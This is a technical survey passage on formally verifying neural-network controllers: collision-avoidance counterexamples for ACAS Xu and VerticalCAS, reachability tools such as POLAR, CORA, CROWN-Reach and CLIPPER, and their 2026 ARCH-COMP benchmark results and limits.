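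Since many of the unsafe cases involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the position and speed steps. They then proved the rounded system safe, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. This speed range leaves out most ordinary flight, since its lower end, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and refinement led to a real counterexample at 964.1 feet per second, in which the two aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other, just inside the limit.

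Collisions can also happen with a slow intruder. In a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, the advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle that the network receives jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Random simulation can also find collisions, but it misses these extreme cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million random encounters. Over 150 million runs, the fastest aircraft to collide flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

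### VerticalCAS and the pilot's choices

VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend. Julian and Kochenderfer built it as an example for *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), basing it loosely on an early ACAS X prototype. It has nine small ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. In this example, the intruder flies level, and the pilot can respond to most advisories with a range of accelerations. For "climb at least 1500 ft/min", the pilot can accelerate at anywhere from g/4 to g/3, where g is gravitational acceleration.

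Julian and Kochenderfer's proof works forward in time. They divided the states into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find every advisory that could occur in each cell, which took 175 hours of processor time. They then computed a set of reachable states, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and it contained no collision for any acceleration in the permitted ranges. The proof failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. A late response can carry the aircraft past the intruder's altitude, which makes the system reverse its advice while the pilot is still following the old advice. This can repeat until the two aircraft collide. The proof succeeded again when they prevented the system from reversing its advice more than once.

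The ARCH-COMP version has a different specification, in which the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. It must stay more than 100 feet from the intruder's altitude at each of the next ten seconds, whichever of the allowed accelerations the pilot chooses. Sasaki and colleagues give the advised climb rates as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second. Julian and Kochenderfer's original uses feet per minute, which is more plausible because 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. The competition report gives no unit for the starting rates, but the equations add them to the altitude once per second, so they must be in feet per second.

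The tools analysed one fixed strategy for the pilot rather than every choice of acceleration. The strategy used either the middle of the allowed values or the "worst" value, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder at that step.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | "Middle" strategy | "Worst" strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
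| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight results. JuliaReach ran only the "middle" strategy and agreed on those four. No run took longer than 0.4 seconds.

A violation under either strategy refutes the specification, because the pilot is allowed to act that way, but a proof under one strategy covers only that strategy. At 22.5 feet per second, for example, the "middle" pilot is safe but the "worst" one is not. Even the "worst" strategy may not be the most dangerous overall, because it looks only one step ahead, and another acceleration could lead to a state where the network gives worse advice. Three choices per second allow up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences over ten seconds, and each result covers only the sequences that one rule selects. The specification therefore fails for the three faster descents and remains unproved for the slowest.

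No advice could have prevented the failures at descent rates of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, so they are not evidence against the networks. An aircraft 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second would be only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, even with the strongest climb in the model. None of these violations is a collision, because the aircraft remain horizontally separated for at least another 15 seconds after the ten steps end.

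### Meeting in the middle

Bak and Tran's backward steps are exact because their plant is linear under each command. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear plants by over-approximating the backward sets and combining them with forward analysis. The method divides the time steps into a long forward part and a short backward part. To prove that the system avoids a region, it computes an outer set containing every state that might enter the region during the backward part. The forward sets must not overlap the region, and the last of them must not overlap the outer set either.

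FABRIC proves that the system reaches a goal by computing an inner set, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal. The last forward set must lie entirely inside this inner set. An outer set can't be used for this proof because it may include states that miss the goal. The algorithm finds an inner set by sampling states from the outer set, fitting a box to those that reach the goal, and using forward analysis to check the whole box.

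Tight outer sets are hard to find because the analysis must initially allow for every state in the operating domain. FABRIC computes a box around the possible earlier states, uses that box as the new domain and repeats the calculation. On a six-variable model of a rotating body, this made the outer set about 200 times smaller.

Whether FABRIC saves time depends on the problem. For a model car with 50 time steps, only the last three of which were analyzed backward, FABRIC proved each property four to seven times faster than forward analysis alone. A single forward run proves both the avoid and the reach property, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each. It was still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster at proving both. FABRIC was slower on an easy problem with a cart and a rotating weight, and on the rotating body it took up to twice as long as forward analysis to prove both properties.

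### Proofs without a time limit

FABRIC still covers a fixed number of steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* removes this limit for vertical collision avoidance. Its control envelopes reduce closed-loop safety to an open-loop check. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving what holds after every possible run of a system that combines computer decisions with differential equations. The proof that an envelope is safe uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out a collision and remains true after each control period if the controller stays within the envelope.

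This approach avoids the growing error of step-by-step reachability, but someone must find the invariant and prove it from the equations of motion. Applying the paper's method to vertical collision avoidance networks also exposed unsafe advice. However, an envelope can be stricter than safety requires. Advice that breaks it loses the guarantee, but a collision follows only if later advice fails to correct the course.

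## The ARCH-COMP benchmarks: ReachNN, POLAR and the tools of 2026

The racing-car and aircraft studies each built their models for one machine, but developers need shared problems to compare tools. Since 2019 the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) has provided them in a yearly competition category called Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS). The category began with three tools and five problems. In 2026 it had twelve problems and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach.

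The category does not rank tools. Sasaki and colleagues say that agreeing on common problems took compromises, which may favour some tools over others. All tools now run on the same server, but their programming languages still affect their running times. Entry is voluntary, so a missing tool has not necessarily fallen behind. Verisig, ReachNN and POLAR took part in earlier years. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools, including NNV, which did not enter in 2026.

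### From one polynomial to one per neuron

ReachNN replaces the whole network with a single polynomial and bounds the error. It runs the network at evenly spaced grid points and uses the outputs as the coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial. For a function f of one input t between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is f(0)(1 − t)² + 2f(½)t(1 − t) + f(1)t². Because this needs no derivatives, it also works for ReLU networks. To bound the error, ReachNN compares the polynomial with the network at sample points, then adds an allowance for the gaps between those points, based on how fast the network's output can change.

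The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 2 in each input needs three grid points per input, so a network with two inputs needs 9 coefficients and one with 12 inputs needs 3¹² = 531,441. ReachNN\*, the later version, could handle only networks with a single output. On one problem with four state variables, it took 13,350 seconds and Huang and colleagues had to move it to a machine with more memory, while their own tool, POLAR, took 30 seconds.

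POLAR approximates each neuron separately. A neuron's activation function has one input, so a degree-2 polynomial needs only three coefficients, however many state variables the plant has. On [−1, 1], ReLU's values at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, so only the last term of its degree-2 Bernstein polynomial remains. That term is t², where t = (x + 1)/2, so the polynomial is (x + 1)²/4. ReLU is convex, and the Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below it. The gap is widest at x = 0, where ReLU is 0 and the polynomial is 0.25. ReLU(x) is therefore (x + 1)²/4 plus an error in [−0.25, 0].

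POLAR centres this error by lowering the polynomial by 0.125, which leaves an error of ±0.125, half that of the straight line in the two-neuron example. Bounding the same polynomial's error with ten samples and an allowance for the gaps between the samples would give about ±0.40.

For smooth neurons, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one with the smaller error after substituting in the previous layer's result. A polynomial that approximates the neuron more accurately on its own can have a larger error after this substitution. Huang and colleagues show this with two cubic approximations of a sigmoid. The one with the smaller initial error has an error of about ±0.047 after substitution, compared with ±0.025 for the other.

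### Keeping errors symbolic

Each layer multiplies the error intervals of the previous one by its weights, and enclosing the result in an upright box every time makes the bounds looser than necessary. Suppose that two errors fill the square from −1 to 1 on both axes, and that each of two layers rotates it by 45 degrees. After the first rotation, the smallest upright box around the square reaches from −1.41 to 1.41 on each axis. The second layer rotates that box, and enclosing it again gives −2 to 2. But two rotations of 45 degrees make a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself, so the correct range is still −1 to 1.

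POLAR avoids this with symbolic remainders. It stores the original box and the product of the matrices, and computes an interval only at the end. This works for the linear part of each layer's polynomial, but the higher-degree terms still produce ordinary intervals. The extra bookkeeping grows with the square of the number of layers.

Huang and colleagues tested the two techniques on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. From a small starting set, symbolic remainders cut the width of the final error by a factor of about eight. From the full starting set, only the version with both techniques and polynomials of degree 4 finished, in 1,271 seconds. It used Bernstein polynomials for 3% of the neurons. Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three of the 50 control periods, by which point its error had reached 10¹⁵. NNV ran out of memory in the first period. Across the other test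 problems, POLAR was on average eight times faster than the next fastest tool, and at most 71 times.

*POLAR-Express* reports a further speedup from processing the neurons of a layer in parallel. The quadrotor benchmark took 529 seconds on 12 threads, compared with 1,007 on one. The new version was the only one of the seven tools tested to reach an answer on every problem. These comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, and several of the other tools have improved since.

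### Four ways to carry a set

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of a zonotope's coefficients and so can have curved sides. For example, the points (α, α²) trace part of a parabola. Shared coefficients preserve the link between state and command, as they do in NNV's star sets. Xie and Alanwar show that the image of a polynomial zonotope under a polynomial map is exactly another polynomial zonotope, but that no polynomial zonotope, whatever its degree, equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval. A tool must therefore approximate the sigmoid and add an error term.

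CROWN-Reach encloses each command between two linear functions of the state, a technique from open-loop verification. It combines these functions with Taylor models of the plant, which it computes with Flow\*, and analyses pieces of the starting set in parallel. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but carries sets through the network as zonotopes.

immrax turns the problem into a simulation of a larger system. In the simplest case, it replaces each state variable with a lower and an upper bound, and derives equations of motion that keep the true value between them. One run of this doubled system then bounds every run of the original. A second method in immrax does the same with polytopes, which can fit more closely than boxes.

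### Results in 2026

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all keep the network's control period, and their results never contradicted one another. All three verified the model car, the single pendulum, the rotating rigid body and three specifications for a cart with a rotating weight. They also all refuted the specification for a simple airplane model, because a run from one corner of the starting set drifts too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. Their results differ on harder problems.

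| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | smaller start only, 10 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust controller | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | smaller start only, 7.5 s |
| CartPole | smaller start only, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | no result |

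The quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, within a horizon of 5 seconds. Its three position and three velocity variables each start between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to cover this set. JuliaReach's proof holds only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, which is a hundredth of the range in each of the six variables and a trillionth of the volume.

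The navigation problem tests whether training can make a network easier to verify. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and must steer the robot past the same obstacle. The standard controller was trained on individual states, while the robust one was trained on sets of states, with each weight update based on the whole set. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, which it could verify only by repeated splitting. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. Since the networks are the same size, the difference comes from how they respond to their inputs.

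On the double pendulum, the controller labelled "more robust" had to meet tighter limits than the one labelled "less robust", so their results are not a fair comparison of the two. All three tools refuted the specification for the "more robust" controller, and two of them verified the specification for the "less robust" one.

No tool has yet solved spacecraft docking from the full starting set. The plant is linear, but the specification sets a nonlinear limit on the craft's speed. For 40 seconds, the speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002054 times the distance from the target in metres. Sasaki and colleagues blame this limit for the difficulty. The starting set also leaves very little margin. A craft that starts at (70, 70) with a velocity of 0.28 along each axis is moving at 0.396 metres per second, and its limit there is 0.403, so the proof fails at once if a tool overestimates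 the speed by 2%. JuliaReach succeeded when the starting velocities were at most half as large, which lowers the speed in this example to 0.198.

In CartPole, a neural network balances a pole on a moving cart, running once every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. During the last 2 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA's results list the problem as verified, with an asterisk because the proof covers only 40% of the starting range in each of four variables, or 2.6% of the starting set's volume.

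The twelve problems have been the same since 2024, and the outcomes in 2026 were almost identical to those of 2025. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach, for instance, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, while open-loop tools can handle much larger ones. Sasaki and colleagues suggest adding larger networks and more complex plants.

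### CLIPPER: splitting in the middle of a run

Researchers also use the benchmarks to test tools outside the competition. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents one such tool, CLIPPER. CLIPPER treats the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the network and of the plant's equations for every time step. It places a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each neuron and on each nonlinear term of the plant, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. It combines these bounds across many steps, which preserves the dependence of later states on the starting state.

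If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a neuron's input, or the range of a state variable at any time step. It estimates which split would tighten the bounds most, makes it and repeats. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces each, allowing splits in the middle of the run made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

CLIPPER never cut a neuron on these benchmarks. The model car's network has 500 neurons, but the first analysis left the sign of the input undecided for only seven. The plant accounted for most of the error and, for the racing car, most of the verification time.

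Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 discrete-time specifications, four of which do not hold in discrete time. The table gives the seconds each tool needed to prove the other eight. A dash means the tool found no proof. The table leaves out two older tools that support only three of these eight.

| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
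| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Cart with rotating weight | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| Model car | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Rotating rigid body | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, standard | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – |

CLIPPER proved the most, but CORA was faster on the model car and both navigation problems. CLIPPER encloses each reachable set in an axis-aligned box, which fits badly when the set rotates, so it needs more splitting.

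These results don't replace those of the competition. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the quadrotor in the competition but not here. The plant here is different, and Akinwande and colleagues had to change CROWN-Reach's source code because the tool has no discrete-time mode.

They also tried a larger network, which brakes a car using camera images produced by a generative network. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly with a braking-distance argument that requires no analysis of the network, and 2,752 remain undecided.

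### What "verified" covers

CLIPPER's discrete-time plant uses Euler's method, the competition's rule for converting the equations of motion to discrete time. The method holds the rate of change at the start of each step constant for the whole step. As a result, a specification that is true for the original equations can be false for the discrete-time plant.

In one benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight is attached to a spring. Its position x and velocity v obey x′ = v and v′ = −x + 0.1 sin θ, where θ is the angle of the weight. Two of the benchmark's specifications require the cart to reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6 within 5 seconds. All four tools in the competition verified both specifications, but the specifications fail in discrete time.

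Without the weight, the size of the swing, √(x² + v²), would stay constant, but an Euler step of half a second multiplies it by √1.25, or about 1.12. The weight can reduce it by at most 0.05 per step. The swing starts at 0.86 or more, so it is at least 0.97 after two steps and keeps growing. No point in the goal has a swing above 0.93, so the cart cannot be in the goal from the second step on, and it is far from the goal at the start and after the first step. So no controller could reach the goal in the Euler model, and the failure is not evidence against the networks.

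The result for the single pendulum also depends on the model. Its specification fails in discrete time and in immrax's continuous version. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result for the rotating rigid body as falsified in one place and verified in another, so it supports neither conclusion.

A discrete-time proof also does not cover the times between steps. Xie and Alanwar, whose proofs also concern a discrete-time system, describe how to cover them. A tool can bound the difference between the discrete step and the true motion, add that bound to the set at every step, and then enclose the motion within each step.

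Soundness proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, which can make a bound slightly too tight. A tool can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but the competition's results do not show which tools do so throughout. Ordinary rounding errors are around one part in 10¹⁶ per operation, so they are unlikely to invalidate a proof with a clear margin.

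Programming errors can do more damage, since they can invalidate results even when the method is sound. In the tests for *POLAR-Express*, the sets that CORA computed for the quadrotor did not contain some simulated runs, so they were not over-approximations. The 2026 result for the quadrotor is more credible because CROWN-Reach reached the same verdict by a different method.
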